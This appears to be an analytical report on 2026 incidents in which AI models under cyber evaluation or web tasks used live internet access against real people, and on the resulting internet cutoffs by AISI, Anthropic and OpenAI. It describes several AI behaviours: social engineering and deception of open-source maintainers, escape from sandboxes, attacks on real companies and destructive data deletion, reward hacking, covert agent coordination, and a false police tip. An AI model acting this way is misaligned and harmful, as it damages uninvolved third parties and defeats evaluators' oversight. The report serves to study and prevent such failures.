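# Cutting internet access for AI models under test, and deciding when to restore it

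## What internet access means in a cyber evaluation

A cyber evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers and governments run these tests, often before a model's release, to learn how much damage an attacker could do with it. Some of the most demanding tests gave the model a connection to the real internet. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that models in one of its evaluations had used that connection against real people and organisations, as its *Incident Report* describes. AISI and the AI developer Anthropic then cut internet access for their tests, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cut it for training its most advanced models and for most evaluation. All three plan to keep these restrictions until better controls exist. The effect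 of the restrictions depends on what the connection was for and how much access the models had before.

### Who runs the tests, and how a run proceeds

Developers usually test their own models first. In late 2024, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, the head of cybersecurity testing on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team started a thousand copies of an AI program at once, each instructed to break into a simulated target and steal data. Outside bodies then check and extend the developers' work. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, argue that the pace and commercial pressure of development can leave a company with blind spots, and note that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had been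 evaluating OpenAI's models for cyber and other national-security capabilities for more than a year when OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Private firms such as Irregular also test models for developers. In this report, "evaluator" covers all of these, including the developer.

The simplest format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security challenge that the model solves by retrieving a protected piece of data, the flag. Having the flag is good evidence that the attack worked, so a program can mark the answer. A cyber range is a larger, simulated network that the model has to attack from a starting point inside it or at its edge, and it can also end in a flag. The definition in the European Cyber Security Organisation's *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025) includes simulated users and internet services, so a range can imitate the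 internet without being connected to the real one.

A run begins with a task prompt. In AISI's July test, as OpenAI (2026) describes it, the prompt instructed the model to act as a cybersecurity expert, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. It listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. The model then works as an agent, taking many steps on its own with tools such as a command line or a browser. At each step, the model writes a command, and a program around the model, called the scaffold, runs it on a machine and returns the output. The model uses that output to write the next command, and this continues until it submits a flag or runs out of budget. The machine sits in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is supposed to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

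AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest cyber range so far, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the details. The two OpenAI models started on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) with no login for the company's network. They had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password from the research part of that network. Both did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429.

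Scores like these depend heavily on the set-up. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended, both of which made the models look more capable. Other settings make them look less capable. AISI has found, for example, that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes the capability that a test measures. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation, and it explains most of what follows about connections and filters. A test that misses a dangerous ability misleads whoever is deciding whether to release the model. AISI therefore presents its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

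### Why the connection was on and the filters were off

To aid elicitation in its July test, AISI gave the agents live access, meaning a connection from the sandbox to the real internet, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. These goals call for different amounts of access. An agent that only needs tools can get them from a short list of approved sites, or from copies the evaluator saved beforehand. Matching a human attacker requires broader access, since an attacker can look up anything, rent servers and write to strangers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls controlled internet access "at times critical" because threat scenarios lose fidelity without it. The firm also mentions running thousands of simulations before a model's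 release, typically within 48 to 72 hours and with settings that differ from one experiment to the next. On that schedule, an open connection is probably easier than working out in advance what every run will need.

A cyber classifier is a filter that developers use in public products to detect and block harmful cyber requests. In a cyber evaluation, nearly everything the agent does is a harmful cyber request. Irregular reports that most classifiers flag most of a model's legitimate offensive actions during a test. A low score with the classifier on might therefore mostly reflect the filter rather than the model's ability. AISI can have the filters disabled because the developers trust it as a testing partner. Some evaluations go further than disabling filters. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes researchers working with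 "helpful-only" variants of a model, which lack the guardrails of the released version.

Each choice makes sense on its own, but together they meant that an agent could turn from the simulated network to the real one with neither a closed route nor the usual filter to stop it.

AISI says that both choices "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations". That is probably a fair description of the hardest cyber tests, with some qualifications. AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations. OpenAI says that Irregular's CTF-style tests of OpenAI models were supposed to have no internet access. The software developer Simon Willison found the lack of any network sandboxing the most surprising thing in AISI's technical report, and thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in that configuration attacked real targets (Willison, 2026).

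By AISI's own account, open internet access became the default mostly through habit. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. It also did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the internet, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. An agent that can barely finish a CTF task does little harm with a browser, but one that works for thirty hours and writes its own tools could do more. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time.

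### Four degrees of connection

"Internet access" covers several different arrangements, and installing software shows how they differ. Suppose an agent needs a program that its machine lacks. On a Linux system, it can try to install the package containing that program with one command. The package manager, which handles installations, looks up the address of a repository (a server that stores packages), downloads the package and any others it depends on, and unpacks them.

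The agent usually starts with some tools. The Zero Energy machine ran Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. According to US Cyber Range's *Managing Kali Linux Stability in Courses*, Kali comes with vulnerability scanners, password crackers and network analysers already installed, and its packages receive continuous updates.

With **open internet** access, the installation works. If the repository lacks the tool, the agent can search the web and download it from a code-hosting site or a stranger's home page. The connection also carries traffic outward, so the agent can open accounts, send messages, upload files, publish a package and probe any public-facing server. No technical barrier blocks these actions while allowing the download, so only the wording of the prompt and whatever restraint the model acquired in training can prevent them.

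A sandbox does not necessarily help here. In July AISI ran its agents in virtual machines that isolated them from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The sandbox protected AISI but not the people at the other end of the connection, whom it was not set up to protect.

Filtered access uses egress controls, which are rules on what traffic may leave the sandbox. The strictest common form is an allowlist, which permits only named destinations. Evaluators often enforce it with a proxy, an intermediate server that receives each request from the sandbox and forwards it only if the destination is allowed. A software installation, for example, works only if the repository it downloads from is on the list.

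An allowlist that only names permitted sites doesn't limit what an agent can do on them. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, is an obvious site to include if agents need to download security tools, but it is also where an agent in the July incident tried to slip malicious code into a real project. Allowing GitHub without further restriction would have left that route open. A narrower rule might allow downloads from the site but block sign-ins and uploads.

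The proxy is also a weak point, because it has to be both reachable from the sandbox and connected to the internet. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that in a separate incident in July, OpenAI models under internal test reached the open internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a proxy that stored software packages to make installations safe.

With **stored copies**, the evaluator saves web pages, documents and packages in advance and serves them from inside the closed environment. The agent can install a package if someone saved it, but it gets the version that was current on the day of the copy. For a system like Kali, where packages change all the time, the copy goes out of date quickly. The agent can search and read the saved material, but nothing else on the web, and it cannot register an account, write to anyone or change a page that other people will see.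 OpenAI built a large collection of this kind for its models, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* calls an "offline world" of indexed and cached web material.

With no outside route, the sandbox connects only to the range, the simulated network that the agent attacks. If the agent tries to install a package, the installation fails unless the package is already on the disk or on a server within the range. The agent can still attack every machine in the range, and it keeps its installed tools and everything the model learned in training, which for a recent model includes a great deal about software flaws. It can also write the missing program itself. Help Net Security reports that the models built or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, so for the strongest models a failed installation may add time and expense without deciding the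 result. A weaker model might get stuck there, and its score would then partly measure how well it programs.

An evaluator can combine these degrees of access, for example by serving most content from stored copies and allowing two or three live sites, or by starting a test closed and opening it in stages. Diario TI favours opening access in stages, starting with simulated networks, then moving to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data, and using real external systems only in exceptional cases.

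### What stays connected after a cutoff

A cutoff is an evaluator's decision to withdraw live internet access from a whole class of tests. It applies to the agent's environment, but the model usually runs elsewhere. The leading commercial models are closed, by which Hurel and colleagues mean that outsiders can reach them only through controlled interfaces, such as a programming interface that lets one computer send requests to another. At every step of a run, the scaffold sends the latest output to the developer's servers and receives the model's next command. Irregular mentions runs of hundreds of such turns. An "offline" evaluation by an outside body can therefore produce steady internet traffic throughout.

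The connection to the model developer's servers need not give the agent any internet access. If the scaffold runs outside the sandbox, it can connect to the developer while the machine that executes the commands stays offline. If the scaffold runs inside, the sandbox needs a route to the developer's servers, which amounts to an allowlist with one entry. Some developers also offer web search as a feature of the model service. An evaluator has to turn this off separately, or live web pages will come in through the model service even if the sandbox is fully isolated.

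Even when a developer tests its own model on its own machines, other services still need a connection, though in principle everything could run inside one closed network. After its July incident, OpenAI reduced the links through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication (checking identities at sign-in), according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company then had AI agents attack these services, and in almost every one the agents found weaknesses that gave limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since applied patches and tightened the network restrictions. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company still regards complete isolation as unfeasible for now because certain monitoring and testing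 processes require outside connections.

The stricter alternative is an air gap, a physical separation of the computers from the internet. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would require research teams stationed at sites around the world, and that he doubted the extra security would justify the cost. Disconnecting a single test machine running a small model is much easier than disconnecting a whole data centre, but the models that worry evaluators don't run on one machine.

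"No internet" normally means the agent has no intended route out, although the systems around it have several. Evaluators can also be wrong about which setup they are running. In Irregular's tests of OpenAI models, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One of the models exploited a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise.

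## What tested models did with live access in 2026

In several 2026 tests, including Irregular's misconfigured ones, a model ended up acting on real systems. In some cases the evaluator had granted internet access, and in others someone had left it on by mistake. In at least two, an agent got past barriers meant to contain it. The best documented case is AISI's July incident, in which the evaluator had granted access.

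### The AISI runs of 25 to 28 July

AISI ran seven models through a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the ranges. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, meaning actions outside the intended scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

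On those figures, Mythos 5 strayed in about one run in five, and Sol in one in 35. The rates deserve some caution because the runs affected one another, so the nine runs were not nine independent decisions to target outsiders. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used this material. In Sol's run, according to OpenAI, the model reused an access token (a string that works like a password) that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent.

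That agent's run was the most serious. According to extracts from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison, the agent searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and found a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the task. It then submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) containing malicious code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts something the target relies on and waits for the target to install it. The agent also researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. If the project had no link to the range, a successful attack would have harmed strangers without bringing the agent closer to the flag.

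The agent also emailed both maintainers under made-up names and sent files through an online transfer service to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. AISI had never before seen a tested model use social engineering (manipulating people to get past a security barrier) against real people. The agent planted hidden instructions for automated coding assistants to read and follow, a technique known as prompt injection.

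A GitHub user, identified by SC Media as Sinan Can Demir, 24, then warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and used a second account to vouch for the code. According to a summary of its reasoning in Willison's extracts, the agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its denial so that the two would look unconnected.

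Sol's two actions were milder. It used the leftover token to check whether a machine inside the range was fetching updates from GitHub. It also registered accounts with outside network services and made a server in its own environment reachable from the public internet, with attack code on it for software running on the range. The setup failed, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server. AISI classed both actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and the task did not require them.

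### Detection, and what limited the harm

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

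An hour is fast, but the alert came late. The unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, and the timeline of the worst run covers 34.5 hours. AISI detected the strange traffic afterwards through its general monitoring, and had no monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. Detection was also partly luck, because the agent happened to use Tor. If it had pursued the maintainers over an ordinary connection, AISI might have learned of the attack much later, perhaps from the maintainers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 past transcripts (the logs of what an agent wrote and did) for similar behaviour.

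AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. Harm was avoided largely because of people who had no part in the test. A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment meant for such material, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Opening the code on an ordinary computer could have caused harm. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

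### What AISI thinks went wrong

AISI gives several contributing causes, the first of which is persistence. The agents had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it, including ways that involved deceiving people, though nobody had told them to do so.

The second cause is a fault in the task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within its scope. According to a summary that appears with Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, this happened because AISI sometimes gave the newer range the older range's instructions. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, but says this can't be the full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

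The remaining causes concern the internet connection, which AISI had left open without dedicated monitoring or rules for its use. The prompt's list of systems described only part of the boundary, and no instruction prohibited social engineering.

AISI did not vary these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Differences between models suggest that the choice of model also mattered. Five models took no unsanctioned action on the same two ranges, and Sol took far fewer such actions than Mythos 5 in a similar number of runs. Some of that difference may reflect restraint, but some may only mean that a weaker model got stuck before attacking a stranger's project looked useful.

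### Connections left on by mistake

Two days after AISI's alert, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It had searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six, across three incidents, in which a model used that access to break in. All six runs were CTF tasks in an environment that Irregular provided. The prompts described the model's whole environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection live without either of them knowing.

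Anthropic judged at the time that the incident with the most serious impact involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and attacked it. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic later reported that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

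An agent with live access can harm people it has never targeted. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, because documents in the exercise suggested that the fictional company would install a package with that name. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely downloads packages to scan them for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

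In the third incident, an internal research model that could not reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic wanted that response, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's July search had missed the relevant transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further case of similar severity. The total is four incidents and seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

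Finding only seven such runs among so many is weak evidence that models behave well once they are online. Claude could have reached the internet in all 141,006 runs, but it probably did so in far fewer. The 481 million transcripts included a great deal of material unrelated to cyber evaluations.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three, from April, for about three. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached before its July post had not noticed anything either. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had identified the first three cases by the following day. The evidence had been in the logs all along, but in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards and had relied largely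 on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, reasoning that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It has since partly withdrawn that explanation, but not the part about operational failures. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

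Irregular, the supplier in these cases, is also linked to incidents at other developers. An evaluator that serves several developers can pass one configuration error on to all of them. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a test in which an OpenAI model exploited a real website and then operated it with credentials it found there. OpenAI says the fictional target's name coincided with a real domain, as in the Opus 4.7 case, so the two may have involved the same exercise. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents at other developers in the same testing environment, apparently including Meta. A headline from the trade outlet ITPro, which accompanies Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, names Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber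 tests after Claude AI hacks* that Reuters also counts Meta among the companies with similar incidents.

Sandbox misconfigurations are more common than the incidents they cause. Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found that the models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems.

### Isolation that failed

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search had a different cause. OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment through the flaw in the package-storing proxy. Fortune (2026) reports that they then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

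Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its statement, published on 16 July and reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes an attack run "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent system, which gained unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that they were probably its own. According to a headline in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026), which cites unnamed sources, OpenAI did not notice for a week, until well after the threat was over.

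This incident was also far larger than the other cases. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scored.

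Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and AISI intends to have METR review its case as well. METR's work matters partly because most of the public facts about the 2026 incidents come from the organisations whose tests went wrong, and those organisations have an interest in how the incidents are portrayed.

OpenAI had a second failure on 20 September, this time during training rather than an evaluation. An agent got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the training run. The outside effects look trivial next to those of the Hugging Face attack, but the failure happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its controls.

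### Ordinary web tasks

All the evaluations described so far asked the model to attack something, but on 9 October Anthropic published findings that models had also misused live access during ordinary web work, such as searching for information and filling in forms. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

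Search Engine Journal describes incidents involving four models. When Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool, it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculations. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times despite instructions to stop before the final submission, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. Mythos 5 twice reached public data that normally requires payment, using access tokens that government websites send to every visitor's browser.

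In one case, Haiku 4.5 wrote a false police tip while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in the tip form and claimed to recall a person fitting the suspect's description close to one of the streets that the police had named. In fact, the police had given no such description there. The model's instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

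The tip was submitted on 18 July. The police department says it went to spam and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than its cyber incidents, with minimal real-world effect, which seems fair on the facts so far. But they weaken the idea that the trouble comes only from telling a model to behave like a hacker. By Anthropic's account, many of them began with an unclear or impossible task, as AISI's incident did. A model that can't finish its task looks for a workaround, and with live internet access that workaround may involve somebody else's server.

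### Which cases a cutoff would have prevented

A cutoff is most relevant to AISI's incident and Anthropic's web tasks, where the evaluator had granted internet access. Without a connection, the Mythos 5 agent could not have written to the maintainers, and the Philadelphia police would not have received a tip. It is slightly uncertain whether a cutoff would have held in AISI's case, because the agents already had internet access and didn't need to attack the sandbox. A rule about evaluations would not have covered one of Anthropic's web cases, which happened while a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work.

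Anthropic and OpenAI both intended the environments for the tests that Irregular ran to be offline, so another instruction to keep them offline would have changed nothing. Someone had to check that the connection was off. A cutoff helps here only if it includes such checks, or if it blocks outgoing traffic for a whole facility so that one wrong setting can't connect a model to the internet.

The Hugging Face attack started from an environment that was already closed to the open internet, so a cutoff would not have stopped it. In the September training run, the agent got around a filter, and removing the filtered route altogether might have contained it.

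| Cause | Case | Time until discovery | Who discovered it | Would a cutoff have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted | AISI's cyber ranges, July | Up to three days | AISI's security monitoring | Very probably |
| Access granted | Anthropic's ordinary web tasks, published 9 October | 72 days for the police tip | Anthropic | Yes in evaluations, no in internal use |
| Access left on by mistake | Anthropic's four incidents, January to July | Up to about seven months | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | Only with a check that the connection was off |
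| Access left on by mistake | OpenAI and Meta models in Irregular's tests | – | Irregular, in OpenAI's case | Only with a check that the connection was off |
| Isolation broken | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July | Days for Hugging Face, about a week for OpenAI | Hugging Face | No |
| Isolation broken | OpenAI's training run, 20 September | – | OpenAI | Possibly, if it had removed the filtered route too |

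## The case for cutting access until new controls exist

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cutoffs within about three weeks of one another in October 2026. The cutoffs cover different activities, and none has an end date.

| Organisation | Announced | What loses live access | Condition for restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 1 October | Cyber evaluations that use agents | Better controls exist |
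| Anthropic | 9 October | All internal evaluations of its agents | Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable |
| OpenAI | 23 October | All training of frontier models, and most evaluation | Safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access" |

### From narrower controls to withdrawal

All three organisations tried something narrower first. On 28 July AISI stopped the evaluations related to its incident and disabled internal access to the most capable models. In August it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and published a plan for resuming them with agents sometimes online. AISI would build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges to preserve "the realism these evaluations need", and internet access would be "actively justified rather than a default". It also promised real-time monitoring and a rethink of how it designs tests.

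AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made all three changes by 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence body. This allowed most evaluation work to resume, but not live access for agents in cyber tests. That is stricter than the August plan, under which a team with a good enough reason could still have connected an agent. AISI calls the work so far one phase of a longer effort, so it probably doesn't yet trust the new controls enough to allow a live connection. Its list of posts, which runs to 26 October, includes no announcement that access had been restored.

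Anthropic widened an existing restriction after finding that its models had misused the web during ordinary tasks. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, the internet cutoff applies to every internal evaluation of the company's agents until Anthropic is confident that it can control and track what they do. Anthropic has also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to ANI. The cutoff doesn't cover agents that staff use for internal work, which Anthropic plans to move to central infrastructure with stronger isolation.

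OpenAI adopted its policy before announcing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a case-by-case approach. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), an "offline world" of stored web pages had already replaced live access in training by 20 September, when a model escaped from it. OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened its containment and restarted on 1 October, three weeks before it told the public about the policy.

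OpenAI's rule for training has no stated exceptions. Its position on evaluation is looser. According to Engadget, the company says only that "most evaluation" does not need the live internet, so an evaluation that does need it could presumably still have it. OpenAI also requires itself to be able to prevent unauthorised access to the open internet at all times, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

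The organisations also faced outside pressure. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) says that Anthropic's disclosures about US government websites prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems. But the organisations also have a serious argument for cutting access that doesn't depend on politics.

### People who never agreed to the test

A company that hires penetration testers to attack its systems and report the weaknesses first agrees on terms with them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on this year's incidents, lists the usual terms: named targets, excluded systems, conditions for stopping, and a duty to notify the client if the tester finds live data. An AI developer and an evaluator can settle these terms between themselves, but they cannot agree to them on behalf of third parties such as an open-source maintainer or the Philadelphia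 police.

When an agent has open internet access, testers can't ask permission from the people it will affect, because they don't know whom it will reach. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular could have asked the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package, because not even the model had chosen those systems. The people affected may also be unable to protect themselves. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July cases learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them.

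Everyone, including the maintainers, benefits from knowing what a dangerous model can do. I think most people would accept that as a reason to run the tests, but it's a much weaker reason to run them where strangers can get hurt, unless there is no other way to get the knowledge. The maintainers benefit no more than anyone else, and they bear nearly all of the risk.

However, the consent argument does not cover reading public web pages, because anyone who publishes one expects people and programs to read it. If consent were the only concern, an evaluator could block attacks, messages and uploads but still allow reading. The case for a full cutoff therefore also depends on evaluators being unable, for now, to allow reading without allowing some of those other activities.

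Anthropic's October findings give that premise some support. According to ANI, Anthropic's models used URL-shortening services, which replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in their internet tools. Mythos Preview attacked the university's server through a tool the university had put online for visitors. In both cases the model had permission to browse and used that access for something else. These are a handful of cases, and better tools might prevent them. Until an evaluator has tested such tools, though, keeping access "read-only" depends partly on how the model behaves.

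Keeping models offline during cyber evaluations is easy to defend, even though OpenAI sells similar models as agents that browse the web and operate apps for users. In these evaluations, the evaluator has switched off the filters and told the model to attack something, and AISI points out that the configurations it tested in July are not commercially available. The defence is weaker for Anthropic's web tasks because Claude Haiku 4.5 is publicly released. If it submits forms against instructions in a test, it may do the same for a customer, and taking the test offline protects only the websites in the test.

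### Why instructions and training were not enough

Evaluators have decent evidence against leaving the internet connection on and relying on the model to behave, but that evidence is less consistent than it first appears.

AISI's incident is weak evidence about whether instructions work, because AISI had not given its agents any rules about using the internet. Anthropic's incident is stronger evidence, because Haiku 4.5 submitted a form against instructions, apparently by mistake. A plain instruction can therefore fail even when the model doesn't intend to break it, and the website still receives the form.

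Anthropic's own diagnosis makes relying on training look worse. The company says that some of its training environments rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools, a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. It is removing or fixing those environments. It is also extending its alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends, from coding to web search and computer use, so the earlier training had not covered browsing well. An evaluator can disconnect a sandbox from the internet the same day, while retraining takes time and doesn't change how existing models behave.

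The number of runs matters here as well. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Suppose that better instructions and training brought the rate down to one run in a thousand, which would be an enormous improvement. An evaluator that performs 3,000 runs before a model's release, a plausible number given Irregular's "thousands", would still have about a 95% chance of at least one such action:

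1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

At one run in ten thousand, the chance is still about 26%. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which AISI's were not. If agents influence one another, the same average rate produces fewer bad batches, with more bad runs in each. Many of the actions would also be trivial, but the evaluator can't choose which ones, and a serious incident could still happen every few releases even if nearly every run goes well.

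AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". In July, containment did depend on that choice, and once the model tested its boundaries, it depended on a maintainer who read the code carefully. AISI says this kind of vigilance would not reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Models improved faster than the rules

More capable agents arrived quickly. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a range that simulated a "small, weakly defended network", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026). Later that year GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautions that this doesn't prove an AI model can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a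 capable security team. The pace matters to an evaluator deciding on internet access because a risk assessment from the spring was out of date by the autumn.

AISI admits that it did not revisit its own assessment quickly enough, even though its own findings had given it warnings. In May it had reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. AISI's list of posts shows that on 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Four days later, agents began acting against outsiders over a connection that AISI had opened based on its experience with weaker models.

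I find this the most persuasive part of the case because it doesn't require anyone to have been careless. When capabilities advance this fast, assessments will lag behind them, so it matters whether access is on or off in the meantime. If nobody reviews the decision for three months, leaving access off gives the evaluator three months of less realistic tests, while leaving it on may harm people who have never heard of the evaluator.

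More capable models also aren't necessarily better behaved. In late September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An institute that had seen that result would have struggled to justify giving the same model live internet access a few days later.

### A connection is easier to check than a character

Evaluators can't test how an agent will act in every situation it might meet online, and its behaviour can vary even when the situation is the same. In Anthropic's reruns, a model that had once stopped an attack usually continued it when restarted from the same transcript. Whether a sandbox can reach the internet is a narrower question. Engineers can list the services that connect the two, test each one, close any holes they find and test again. These fixes don't have to generalise to new situations,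 as a fix to the model's behaviour would.

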